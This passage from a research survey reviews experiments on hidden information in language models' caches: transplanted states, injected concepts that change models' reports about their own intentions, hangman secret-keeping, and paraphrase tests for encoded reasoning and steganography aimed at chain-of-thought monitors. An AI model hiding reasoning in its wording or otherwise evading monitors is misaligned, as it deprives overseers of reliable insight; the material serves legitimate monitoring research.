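In the new GPT-2 copies, neither part is enough, so the test doesn't identify a carrier. The same training recipe evidently produces different arrangements in different runs, so findings about one model's cache may not hold for another model trained the same way.

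The 100% result for prompt entries in the largest model does not reveal a hidden channel. Replacing one question's entries with another's amounts to asking the other question, and random donors also imposed their own answers. Swapping only the entries at the starting number of red balls was enough to get this result, and the text there differs between the runs. The comparison with the smaller, 1-billion-parameter model is more informative. By the last latent step, that model had extracted all the information it needed from the prompt, and replacing the prompt's entries no longer mattered.

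The 8-billion-parameter model seems to barely need its latent steps for these problems. When Ding and colleagues scored its answers before any latent step had run, the correct answer already scored highest in all 32 test cases. Zeroing the latent entries afterwards changed no answers, while zeroing the prompt's entries left 42% of them unchanged. Zeroing the prompt's entries also disrupts the model more generally, but the difference suggests that the model still uses those entries when it answers, even if only to retrieve a result already computed there.

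### Transplanting a state from written reasoning

In written reasoning, the intermediate tokens usually state something, so it is hard to find two runs that differ only in the cache. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) instead ran each question twice, once with the model reasoning step by step (the donor run) and once with a prompt that asked for only the final number (the recipient run). They copied the residual stream at one reasoning token, in one layer, to the last position of the recipient's prompt in the same layer, and let the model continue. They repeated this for every reasoning token in about half of the layers, on 1,319 grade-school maths problems.

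Llama-3.1-8B solved 85% of these problems with written reasoning and 9% without. At least one transplanted state led to the correct answer on 99.5% of the problems, including all but six of the roughly 200 on which the written reasoning had gone wrong.

The criterion of at least one successful transplant per problem is very easy to meet, because each problem allows thousands of combinations of token and layer. In a sample of 100 problems, about 65,000 transplants succeeded, or 650 per problem. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced those successful states with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still led to the correct answer. That is an average of over 130 successes per problem without any information from the reasoning, although they may be concentrated in the easier problems. The average success rate, a more useful measure, was 20% in the early layers and about 30% in the middle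 and late ones, compared with 9% for the recipient without any intervention.

After many transplants, the model ignored the instruction to give only a number and wrote out a solution. It was right in 62.5% of cases when it wrote full reasoning and in 10.8% when it gave only a number. Combining these rates with how often each kind of output occurred suggests that roughly four in five successes came from outputs with written steps or equations, so most successes do not look like the transfer of a stored answer.

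The pattern across tokens also suggests that the states don't carry results, since states that did should work best at numbers and near the end. States at verbs succeeded in 42% of cases, compared with 13% for the numbers going into a calculation. States from the first quarter of the reasoning succeeded in 34%, compared with 22% for the last quarter. A state from the word "find" or "need" probably works because it puts the model back at the start of an explanation, with the question still in its cache.

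Stored answers may still explain part of the effect. When Mehrafarin and colleagues counted only successes that needed fewer than 25 new tokens, states from the last quarter did best. But they had to search at least 50 combinations of position and layer to get that result, so late states do not hold an answer in a consistent place.

### When the reasoning restates the problem

Kudo and colleagues concluded that models work out intermediate results only while they write their reasoning, not when they first read the question. Their main evidence came from probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a value from the hidden states. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and got almost the opposite result. It used minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in as little as one token. A typical problem gives a = 1 + b and b = 2 + 3 and asks for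 a. A probe could predict b in 64% of cases before the model had written anything.

Shalev Merin then replaced the whole hidden state, from layer 12 upwards, either at the end of b's equation or at the last token of the prompt. The value the model wrote for b did not change in any of the 40 pairs. In this format, the reasoning begins by rewriting b's equation, so the model can copy the digits and compute the sum from its own new text. Zero changes in 40 pairs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and this check was not preregistered.

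The two experiments score re-derivation in opposite ways. Mehrafarin and colleagues used the same question in both runs and counted any correct answer as a success, even if the model solved the problem afresh after the transplant. In the retest, the donor had a different value for b, so a model that solved the problem afresh gave its own value and counted as unaffected. The position of the swap also matters, because a state swapped in at the last position of the prompt, where generation starts, can change the whole style of what follows. If the new text restates the problem, later tokens can be computed without an earlier result.

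The result reversed when the model wrote only "b = 5, a = 6", without restating the equation. Replacing the state at the end of b's equation then changed the written b in 96% of pairs. This effect could come from a stored sum or from the token at that position, which is the equation's second digit and can differ between the two prompts. To separate the two, Shalev Merin replaced only the component of the state that varies with the digit, which also changed b in 96% of pairs. Replacing only the component for the sum, after removing everything it shared with the digit's component, changed b in 2%. The full replacement had therefore mostly transferred a digit that was already in the prompt.

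A test without any written reasoning avoids this problem by swapping only positions where the text is the same. Five tokens separate b's equation from the answer: a semicolon, the "a" and question mark of the question, and the "a" and equals sign that begin the answer. Shalev Merin replaced the states at all five, after every layer, using pairs with the same answer but different steps. Suppose the recipient has 1 + 5 and the donor has 3 + 3, so both answers are 6. If the five positions carry b and the model uses it, the recipient should add the donor's 3 to its own 1 and answer 4 instead. This distinguishes an intermediate result from a final answer, which the DeepSeek pairs could not do.

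The predicted answer appeared in 0.3% of the 1,000 pairs that differed in the first digit of b's equation and in 0.2% of the 1,000 that differed in the second. Replacing the state at the differing digit produced it in 90% and 88% of pairs, so the method could detect an effect. Qwen2.5-7B therefore does not pass b alone through these positions. In pairs with different answers but the same number to add, swapping the five positions produced the donor's answer in about 8% of cases, mostly through the equals sign. These positions may carry a nearly finished answer, or b together with the number to add.

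Swap rates this low are hard to interpret without another score. Shalev Merin set a threshold of 10% in advance and calls the 8% result unclear. *Reading Between the Dots* treats a 6.4% swap rate as part of a causal result because the donor's answer also rose more than 200 places in rank. Ranks or log-odds for the Qwen pairs would show whether the other 92% also shifted toward the donor's answer.

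Some stored results show up clearly in an ordinary model. Shalev Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B sentences of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". To answer, the model needs the country, which it never writes. Replacing the whole state at the last token of the city's name with the state from a city in another country changed the answer to that country's capital in 82% to 84% of cases. Replacing just the component for the country, with the city name's component removed, still changed the answer in 79% of pairs among 1,038 cities. Replacing the name's component changed none, which suggests that the whole-state swap did more than move the name.

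A simple readout at the last token of the prompt also identified the country in 92% to 100% of cases from layer 12 on. But replacing the whole state at that token, in any layer tested up to layer 20, did not change the answer. An experimenter who looked for a hidden channel only where the country was easiest to read could have picked a position the answer does not depend on.

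## Editing the cache to change what the model takes itself to have intended

Editing the cache can also change what a model reports about itself. When a user asks a chatbot whether it meant to write a certain word, the answer may come from information stored before the word appeared or from checking afterward whether the word fits the conversation. The answer sounds the same either way, so researchers change what the cache holds about an earlier passage, without changing the words, and then ask the question.

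Most of these edits add a concept. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, made a vector for a word such as "bread" by recording the residual stream just before the reply to "Tell me about bread." and subtracting the average for other words. If an experimenter adds this vector while the model reads a passage, the later layers compute altered keys and values at those positions. The cleanest version of the experiment has four steps:

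1. Fix the text of the opening turns, including the model's own reply.
2. Add the vector in some layers while the model encodes those turns, and keep the resulting cache.
3. Stop adding the vector.
4. Append a question about the earlier turns, and compare the answer with the one from an unedited cache.

If the vector were active while the model wrote its reply, the model might mention loaves and bakeries and then infer the edit from its own words. In one of Lindsey's experiments, the vector stayed on while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 answered whether it detected an injected thought. Lindsey therefore counted only answers that reported the thought before naming it, which were about 20% at the best setting. In one failure, the model denied noticing anything, wrote the unrelated word "amphitheaters" and then changed its verdict. If the text is fixed and the vector is off during the question,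 the model has no altered words to learn from, and the edit can affect the answer only through the cache.

### A concept added to the first turn

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) followed these steps on a 64-layer Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The opening message told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, and the model's fixed reply was a pair of braces. The team added one of nine concepts in layers 21 to 42 while the model encoded both messages. The next message asked whether the model detected an injected thought, and the team measured the probability of "yes" after the words "The answer is".

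The injection raised that probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the opening message also explained how the cache carries earlier states forward and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

Injecting the vector shifted answers to questions with obvious answers by less than 0.2 percentage points, and random noise of the same size had almost no effect. This suggests that the injection doesn't simply make the model more inclined to say yes. However, answers to questions that invite mistakes, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and in several setups they shifted more than answers to the question about injection. Part of the effect may therefore be that the edit shifts any answer the model is unsure of.

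Naming the concept is a harder test. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of concepts and asked for the digit of the injected one, so a leftover tendency to write "truth" would not produce the right answer. They converted the hidden states at layer 62 into probabilities. Perfect identification of nine concepts would give 3.17 bits of information. The model reached 0.61 bits without the explanation of the cache and 1.05 bits with it. With the explanation, it picked "programming" 99.7% of the time when that was the injected concept, but it also picked "programming" in 43% of all cases. It almost never identified cats or bread. The signal weakened in the last two layers, so these figures overstate how well the model's written answers would have identified the concept.

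The model's "yes" doesn't seem to reflect any knowledge of what the researchers did. Telling the Qwen model, falsely, that they had retrained its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. Its best accuracy was 84% (guessing would give 50%), and came from asking whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" after a page of meaningless Latin filler. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanation that had helped the Qwen model reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%, because Llama said yes in 97% of the cases without an injection.

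Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, object that the experiment shows only that the effects of an injection persist in the cache, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. It matters a great deal for claims about introspection but less for hidden channels, because the Qwen model's answer did depend on something stored in the cache and not stated in the text, although the experimenters had put it there.

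### Adding the concept before or after a prefilled word

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on intention. It uses a prefill, which is text that someone else places in the model's reply and that the model must then treat as its own. Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and prefilled the reply with a random word such as "bread". The user then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model typically said it was an accident.

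Lindsey then reran the conversation with the vector for "bread" added at the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled word. The model tended to accept the word as intentional, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Over 50 pairs of sentences and words, the model disowned the word significantly less often when the vector was added in a certain range of layers, with the largest drop slightly past the middle of the network. Adding it at the layer that had worked best for reporting injected thoughts, about two thirds of the way up, had no such effect, so the two kinds of report probably rely on different mechanisms.

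Lindsey ran two controls. In one, he injected a random other word to check that the concept has to match the prefill. In the other, he injected the matching concept at the tokens of the user's later question instead of those of the sentence, and this did not produce a similar drop. "Bread" therefore has to be present at positions before the word, not just active while the model considers its answer.

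The scoring was somewhat generous because it counted a reply as acceptance even if the model first said it had intended the word and then backed away from its odd explanation.

Lindsey concludes that Claude checks the word against a cached prediction of what it was going to say. He also considers whether the model works out afresh, from the raw text, what it would have said. The experiment excludes re-derivation from the words alone, since the words never changed. But if the sentence was about an old clock, the edited cache at those tokens may represent a clock and some bread. If the model re-derived its likely reply from that altered meaning when the user asked, "bread" would look plausible without any stored prediction. Lindsey found that the model could still copy the sentence word for word, but this doesn't show that the meaning was preserved. He also allows for a spectrum of possibilities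 between raw text and stored intention. Editing only the last token before the reply, where he recorded the vectors, would leave the cached sentence intact and make the two explanations easier to separate.

A larger limitation is that an injected vector shows that later tokens can read such a state if it is there, not that the model produces one unaided. A similar problem arose with the neuron that Huang and Liu edited, which could change the model's choice but explained almost none of the difference between ordinary instructions. Removing a natural state would be better evidence than adding an artificial one. An experimenter could let the model choose its own word, erase that word's direction from the cache at the earlier positions, and see whether the model then denies choosing it.

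### Replacing the question in Llama's cache

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) avoid artificial vectors by transplanting cache entries from a real prompt. They wrote eight pairs of prompts with equal token counts. One prompt in each pair leaves the topic open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting"), and the other names it ("Describe haggis" followed by the same words). A system prompt told Llama-3.1-70B there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its reply. The model had to respond to the prompt, examine its answer and end with a verdict.

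To induce a false report, they let the model answer the open prompt freely, which normally led to the verdict "not prefilled". They then replaced the cache entries of the user's message with those from the haggis prompt, and the model reported a prefill that had never happened. In each of the eight domains, this worked for at least one of several starting points of the transplant, which is a lenient criterion. When the transplant started at the first generated token, it worked in five domains.

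To suppress a true report, they prefilled the answer to the open prompt with words such as "Haggis is". They used the five domains in which short prefills reliably triggered detection, where the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was 0.56 to 0.99. After the transplant from the matching haggis prompt, that probability fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

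The transplant still worked when it didn't begin until the model started to analyse its answer, at words like "Now let me". By then the answer was complete, and its cache entries had not changed. So the model compares the answer with the user's message when it has to report, rather than only reading back a verdict it stored while writing.

G. and Lindsey also tested whether the verdict came from a general signal of surprise at unlikely tokens. They had identified directions in the residual stream that track surprise and the model's uncertainty about the next token. At each layer, they computed how the transplant changed the output of attention and then applied only the part of the change along those directions. This did not change the verdict. Applying only the rest of the change reproduced the full effect.

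It is much less clear what the model compares the answer with. G. and Lindsey call it a "cached intent", but the donor prompt names the topic. After the transplant, later positions attend to entries computed from "Describe haggis", while the answer may be about pizza. Anyone shown that question with that answer would suspect tampering. The reverse case has an equally ordinary explanation. "Haggis is" is a natural way to begin a reply to "Describe haggis" but an abrupt way to begin a reply to "Think of a food". When the model chooses for itself, it may first announce its choice, and one published example opens "The concept I've chosen to explain is". The system prompt also told the model to check whether its first sentence used phrasing it would naturally choose. The patched model may just be reading a different question, and the experiment does not distinguish this from a changed intention.

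Tests on newer models give some reason to take wording seriously as an explanation. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, collected harmless either-or questions, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered the same way in seven rephrasings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions as not its own, depending on their position, and never disowned text it had written. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether models flagged the text, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. If models flagged text by comparing it with a stored intention, one would expect content to matter more than style. Content did have some influence. In three of the four models that detected insertions better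 than chance, the odds of a flag were 1.7 to 3.7 times as high when the text went against the model's preference. These tests did not alter the cache, so they cannot show what Llama does, but they make an explanation based on visible text hard to dismiss.

A better donor would have the same words in the transplanted positions. For example, an earlier message could mention a trip to Scotland in one run and a trip to Naples in the other, and "Think of a food" could follow in both. The experimenter would transplant only the cache entries for that request. If the verdict still changed, the wording of the request could not be the reason.

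### Intentions that vary between samples

G. and Lindsey also write that the model settles on a single topic before its first output token. To support this, they sampled 50 answers to each open prompt. In every domain, the topics were much more concentrated than those of the base model, the same network before it was trained as an assistant.

But all 50 runs share the same prompt and therefore, apart from rounding, the same cache up to the point where the answer begins. Suppose 35 of the answers are about haggis and 15 about pizza. The prompt's entries cannot have stored "haggis" in some runs and "pizza" in others, but they can store a leaning, such as 70% haggis and 30% pizza, and the random choice of tokens then determines the topic of each answer. The prompt's entries can hold a fixed plan only for something that comes out the same in every run, or nearly every run.

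A choice that differs between runs can enter the cache only after the runs have sampled different tokens. The first token that differs doesn't have to name the topic. If answers that begin "One dish" tended to be about haggis and answers that begin "The food" tended to be about pizza, the cache could hold the choice for several tokens before the text stated it. This would be a real hidden channel, but it would run through the cache entries for the model's answer, and G. and Lindsey transplanted only the entries for the user's message.

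If the model compares its answer with a stored leaning, it should label answers about topics it rarely chooses "prefilled" more often than answers about its favourite topic, even without any intervention. Checking this would only require collecting more samples and counting the verdicts.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested the sampling argument experimentally. He showed two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text and the same internal state, yet when he asked for the secret afterwards, the answers were spread across all ten options. When the context contained the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. They also kept to a choice in about 99% of cases once it had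 been sampled and become part of the text. The models could therefore retain a choice, but in the first setup they had not made one.

This argument does not rule out a secret that is always the same. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10. In separate runs, they asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. If a model has a number in mind and answers truthfully, its ten rates of "yes" must add up to 1. Eleven of the models almost always said no, so their rates added up to less than 0.05. Their answers therefore do not describe a number they hold, though a model could in principle store a number and deny it.

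One version of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, came close to the ideal, with a sum of 1.085. With nearly deterministic sampling, it said yes to 7 in 89.5% of runs and to 6 in 8.5%, much as it would if it had stored a 7. But the sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3, and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. People also favour 7 when picking a number, so the model may just judge, when asked, that 7 is a likely pick. Distinguishing a stored 7 from a re-derived one would take one of the cache interventions, such as stopping the question's tokens from attending to the entries where the 7 would have to be.

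### Keeping a word secret in hangman

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the same problem in the game of 20 questions. When a player gives up and asks a chatbot what object it was thinking of, the chatbot names one that fits all its earlier answers. If the player regenerates the reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits equally well, so it cannot have settled on either one at the start.

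Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a measurable test in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. A model hosts a game of hangman, where it must choose a secret word and say which guessed letters occur in it. After four turns, they copy the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they ask the model to reveal its word. In each of five others, they ask whether the word is a particular candidate that fits the game so far. One of the five candidates is the revealed word, and the model passes if it confirms that word and rejects the rest.

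Four open models with 20 to 235 billion parameters played 50 games each. When they saw only the public conversation, they passed in 2% to 12% of games. The smallest model often denied every candidate, and a larger one often confirmed several. Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve notes about the conversation, passed in at most 14% of games.

Baldelli and colleagues also give a proof that no such agent can succeed. Suppose the board shows two blanks followed by "zz", and the player guesses J. The host must say yes if its word is "jazz" and no if its word is "fuzz". A model whose only input is the public text has the same probability of saying yes in both cases, so it cannot be right in both. They conclude that such a model cannot stay consistent with one fixed word while the transcript leaves that word undetermined.

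The conclusion is too strong as stated. A model could settle on "jazz" every time it read this particular opening, and either store the word in its cache or re-derive it at each turn. It would then be consistent, even though the transcript would still allow "fuzz". The proof only excludes a secret that varies between games with identical text, and the same limit applies to the cache. The architecture doesn't prevent a constant secret, but the low scores show that these models don't reliably keep one, at least when they play at a moderate level of randomness.

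Writing the secret word down solves most of the problem. When Baldelli and colleagues let the models keep their private reasoning from turn to turn, they passed in 82% to 98% of hangman games. A private note, usually shorter than 100 tokens, brought the largest model to 100%. In both cases, the cache carries the secret forward, but the secret is also written in tokens that the player cannot see and that anyone with the full text can read.

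Results were less clear in a second task, where the model played a patient with a secret illness. Qwen3-32B passed only 16% of the time, even with its reasoning kept. It tended to name the illness in the conversation, which the test counts as a failure, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model lost track of its secret.

Ordinary chat software deletes the private reasoning between turns, which affects what can be concluded about caches from the hangman result. A model may well choose "jazz" in its reasoning and then reply with only four blanks. It can attend to the word while writing the blanks, so their cache entries may contain it. If the software re-encodes the conversation without the reasoning, it replaces those entries with new ones that cannot depend on the deleted word. If it kept the original entries, the word might survive in them, as some of the surnames did in the document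 cache of Ikeda and colleagues. An experimenter could compare the two cases by deleting the reasoning's entries, keeping those of the blanks, and asking the model for its word.

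## Paraphrasing the text and letting the model continue

Most of the interventions described so far change the cache but keep the words fixed. In paraphrase-and-regenerate, a second model instead rewords some or all of the original model's reasoning. The original model then builds a new cache from the reworded text and continues or answers from it. If it does worse, the original wording may have carried information beyond its plain meaning.

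People mostly use paraphrasing to look for encoded reasoning. It is a poor test for hidden channels because the model can usually fill the new cache entries with the same hidden results.

Researchers have used three designs. In the oldest, they reword a chain of thought that the model has already finished, then ask the model for the answer. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that the exact phrasing made little difference to the answers on maths and logic problems. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to be using encoded reasoning on such problems. They also proposed the second design, rewording a long chain at several points while the model is still writing it. In the third, researchers fine-tune a base model on reworded chains and compare it with a copy trained on the originals.

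| Design | Wording | Meaning | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a finished chain, then ask for the answer | All new | Kept if the paraphraser is accurate, usually including the stated answer | The model builds it afresh from the question and the reworded chain |
| Reword each chunk during generation | New in earlier chunks, the model's own in the current one | Kept chunk by chunk, though errors can build up | New entries replace the old ones after each chunk |
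| Fine-tune a base model on reworded chains | The trained model writes its own text in the new style | Learned from examples | An ordinary cache, which nobody intervenes on |

### Why a hidden calculation can start again

The earlier prompt contains the problem 47 × 38 + 12, followed by "Let me work this out carefully". Suppose the model stored the product, 1,786, in the cache at "work". When a paraphraser changes the sentence to "I'll go through the steps one at a time", the stored product is lost. But the problem is still in the prompt, and every position in the new sentence can attend to it. If the model tends to compute products while processing connecting text, it can compute this one again at "steps" and retrieve it when it answers.

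The answer is 1,798 both times, so the experimenter cannot tell whether the cache carried anything. A null result in any of the three designs therefore does not rule out a hidden channel. At most, it shows that the wording did not carry a message. This is a practical concern, because dots and a count helped DeepSeek V3 about equally in the filler experiments.

A paraphrase can still disturb a hidden channel by accident. If the model uses the positions of the text as workspace, a version half as long gives it fewer positions, and accuracy may fall even though the wording held no code. The two versions should therefore have about the same number of tokens. The exact words can also settle a choice that the text has not yet stated, as with the openings "One dish" and "The food" in the earlier example. Swapping one opening for the other would change the topic without removing any message.

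To find out whether the model has restarted a calculation, an experimenter has to intervene on the new cache entries. One way is to place the same reworded text after two different questions and copy the text's entries from one run into the other.

### When the chain still contains the answer

Chains of thought usually end by stating the answer. An accurate paraphraser keeps that statement, so the model can copy the answer regardless of what paraphrasing does to the rest of the chain.

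Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured how much this matters in a related test, which puts errors into a chain instead of rewording it. On 300 grade-school maths problems, errors in the last third of the solution lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia deleted only the closing line that gives the answer and repeated the test, the errors lowered accuracy from 96% to 92%, about a nineteenth of the original effect. The first result alone would therefore overstate how much the model relies on the late steps, because the model was mainly reading the last line.

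Garcia also gave models correct reasoning that ended with a wrong answer. Models with 7 billion parameters almost never gave the right answer. Phi-4, with 14 billion, followed the wrong answer in 30% of cases, and a Qwen model with 32 billion did so in 1%. Larger models evidently rely less on the final stated answer, though they may still use it.

In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, its own reasoning chains for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and made it answer immediately. Masking every occurrence of the correct answer in the chains lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 73.3%. Inserting a false answer up to three times as often as the true one made no difference, so the model was not just picking the most frequent candidate.

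Deleting the stated answer before rewording is therefore a sensible first step, but it leaves the intermediate numbers. When Chen and colleagues masked every letter and kept the numbers and symbols, accuracy rose to 96.0%. When they masked the digits as well as the answer, accuracy fell to zero. If a model can answer from a chain with no readable prose, rewording that prose can hardly reduce its accuracy. The first design is therefore a particularly weak test on mathematics, where paraphrasers tend to copy the equations. The prose may still matter earlier, while the model is choosing what to write next.

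The required answer format also affects the result. With the reasoning removed entirely, DeepSeek V3.1 still solved 46.3% of the problems when it could write freely, because it worked them out again from the question. It solved none when the prompt ended with "Thus, the answer is". Requiring an immediate answer stops the model from redoing the work in writing, but doesn't prevent it from calculating silently at the positions of the reworded chain.

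To block both by removing the question, an experimenter would also have to remove any restatement of it from the chain. Reasoning models often begin by restating the whole question, as one of the published chains does, and for many problems little of the chain would make sense without the restatement. With the answer masked, removing only the prompt's copy of the question lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 73.3% to 63.7%.

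### Rewording while the model is writing

Paraphrasing the text at several points should limit how far an encoded message can travel. Roger and Greenblatt tested how much hidden information survives a single paraphrase. Programs with access to language models hid random messages in answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased the answers, and a decoder tried to recover the messages. Under suitable conditions, none of the schemes conveyed more than 3 bits per kilobyte of text on average.

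At that rate, passing on the number 1,786, which takes about 11 bits, requires nearly 4 kilobytes of text, or around 600 words. Paraphrasing every hundred words would make sending such a message very slow. The limit does not apply if the model restarts a hidden calculation, because it can recompute the number from the question without passing anything through the paraphraser. The limit also comes from the schemes that Roger and Greenblatt could build with 2023 models, and other codes might exceed it.

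Fabien Roger tried the live version at Anthropic in 2025, in exploratory experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paraphraser needs to know where each chunk ends, so the prompt asked the model to put its thoughts into tagged blocks. Even without paraphrasing, the tags cut accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition-style problems, by 7 points. Without this control, a researcher could easily mistake the drop caused by the format for evidence of encoded reasoning.

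One fix is to fine-tune the model on its own chains, split into tagged chunks but not reworded, until the tags no longer hurt its performance. The experimenter then compares tagged chains with and without rewording. The experimenter could also train the model with the paraphraser interrupting it throughout, so that the interruptions become familiar. But the model could then learn a code that survives this paraphraser, or lose one it used before, so the result would be weak evidence about the original model.

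Chunk length matters for both kinds of hidden reasoning. If each chunk is a paragraph, the test misses anything that the model encodes or stores and then uses within the same paragraph, because the paraphrasing happens afterward. This would usually include a result that the model uses twenty tokens after storing it. Sentence-sized chunks would catch more, but the model would then be continuing from text that looks less and less like its own.

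### Training a model on reworded chains

Roger's main experiment in 2025 avoided the interruptions by moving the paraphrase into the training data. It had four steps:

1. Collect 10,000 scratchpads (the private reasoning before an answer) in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved a maths problem correctly.
2. Have Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword them according to rules that standardise the style, with some randomness in the choice of words.
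3. Fine-tune one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the original scratchpads and another on the reworded ones.
4. Let both write their own reasoning for MATH problems, and compare their accuracy on 1,500 samples.

The two accuracies were nearly equal. If the original model had relied on a code in its wording, and the paraphraser had removed it, the second copy should have done noticeably worse. The randomness in step 2 is important because a paraphraser that always replaced a given phrase with the same alternative would only translate a code, and the new model could learn the translation.

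Weaker base models did worse overall, but again it hardly mattered which scratchpads they had learned from. Rewording the scratchpads in separate chunks gave slightly lower accuracy. That comparison is less exact because Roger removed about 10% of the pairs from the main experiment, where the length had changed by more than a quarter, but did not apply this filter to the chunked version.

Two further controls used one of the smaller base models. In the first, Roger randomly deleted words from the training scratchpads. Deleting 5% reduced accuracy slightly and deleting 20% reduced it a lot, with no significant difference between original and reworded text. The larger drop could mean that the deletions broke a fragile code, or that good reasoning is hard to learn from text with a fifth of its words missing.

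In the second control, the model learned to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. It did no better than a model that answered directly, and both did badly. If written reasoning helped mainly by providing extra positions, counting should have recovered some of the benefit. This control is the only part of the study relevant to the cache, because both trained models in the main comparison build ordinary caches and can use hidden channels without restriction.

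The result does not rule out a smaller role for hidden results alongside the written ones. A long maths problem may need more successive steps than the network has layers, and counting cannot supply them. The model could still carry out some steps silently between those it writes down. Larger models might also use the count better.

### What a gap of about one point allows

Near-equal accuracy does not mean that no reasoning was encoded, since the paraphraser may have missed part of the code. Roger offered a rough bound. Let $E$ be the number of accuracy points that come from encoded reasoning, $r$ the share of the link between wording and later reasoning that the paraphrase breaks, and $G$ the gap between the two trained models. If the loss is proportional to the damage, then

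$$G=rE,\qquad\text{so}\qquad E=\frac{G}{r}\le 5G\quad\text{when } r\ge 0.2$$

Roger read the paraphrases and judged that they broke at least a fifth of the link. The observed gap was about 1.4 points, so on this estimate encoded reasoning contributed at most five times that, or about 7 points. Written reasoning added more than 50 points on these problems, so at most about a seventh of that gain came from encoded reasoning.

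Sampling error makes the bound less reassuring. If both accuracies were around 70% and the samples were independent, the difference between them would have a 95% margin of error of about 3.3 points with 1,500 samples per model. The true gap could then be as large as 4.7 points and the bound as large as 23. Roger said that a gap of about 5 points on a new model would be very concerning, so an experiment of this size can barely distinguish a reassuring result from an alarming one. Using the same problems for both models narrows the margin, and more samples would narrow it further.

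Proportional loss is also a strong assumption. A code that repeats its signals could lose a fifth of them and still work perfectly, so $G$ would be zero for any $E$. Roger also mentioned that a small amount of visible reasoning might provide most of the 50 points. The paraphrased model could then score well even if much of the original reasoning had been encoded. The estimate of one fifth is a judgement, and using a tenth instead would raise the 7 points to 14.

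This model may also have had little need to encode anything, because its scratchpads came from runs with a fairly generous length allowance. A model trained under a tight limit has more to gain from packing extra information into each word, so the same experiment on short scratchpads would be a harder test.

### A paraphraser can keep the code or damage the reasoning

Anthropic has since returned to the question in a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety, which has a section titled "Ruling out encoded content in extended thinking". In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) write that the card for Claude Opus 4.6 also reports an evaluation of this kind, using Roger's method. They consider the method poor because either outcome has both an innocent and a worrying explanation.

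If the two trained models do equally well, there may have been no code. But some encodings survive paraphrase, so both models may have had the same chance to learn one. The base model may also have failed to learn the code from 10,000 examples, even in its original form. The paraphraser would then have removed something that neither model could use, and the equal scores would not show whether the model that wrote the scratchpads used a code.

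If the model trained on reworded text scores worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code, but it may also have dropped a necessary step or produced a style that is harder to learn.

Anwar and colleagues measured this damage on summaries of loan applications. A paraphraser with instructions adapted from Roger's kept the content intact in 97% of 600 pairs, as judged by a language model. A more aggressive one, told to disrupt every possible hidden signal, did so in only 84%. In one case it changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of the same amount. On 2,000 summaries without any planted code, the aggressive paraphraser lowered the share of correct rejections from 67% to 59% and raised the share of correct approvals from 71% to 74%. Because these changes partly offset each other, overall accuracy fell by only 3 points.

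Rewording did milder damage to Roger's scratchpads. In one published example, the model correctly finds that csc 330° is −2 and then writes "Actually, hang on. Let me double-check this computation." The reworded version begins "This is wrong." A model trained on such text also learned to write "This is wrong" after correct steps. This damage should widen the gap, which by itself makes Roger's small gap more reassuring. But the standardised style could also have made the text easier to learn, and that gain could have cancelled any loss from removing a hidden code.

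### The steganographic gap

Instead of trying to destroy a possible code, Anwar and colleagues propose to measure who benefits from the text. They compare the model under suspicion, called the Receiver, with a trusted model of similar ability, the Sentinel, which should not know the code. Both attempt a task with and without the suspect text, and they have to answer immediately. Let $U(Y\mid X)$ be the best accuracy a model can reach on the answer $Y$ from the question $X$ alone, and $U(Y\mid X,Z)$ the best it can reach when it also reads the text $Z$. The usable information in $Z$, and the steganographic gap, are

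$$I=U(Y\mid X,Z)-U(Y\mid X),\qquad \Delta=I_{\text{Receiver}}-I_{\text{Sentinel}}$$

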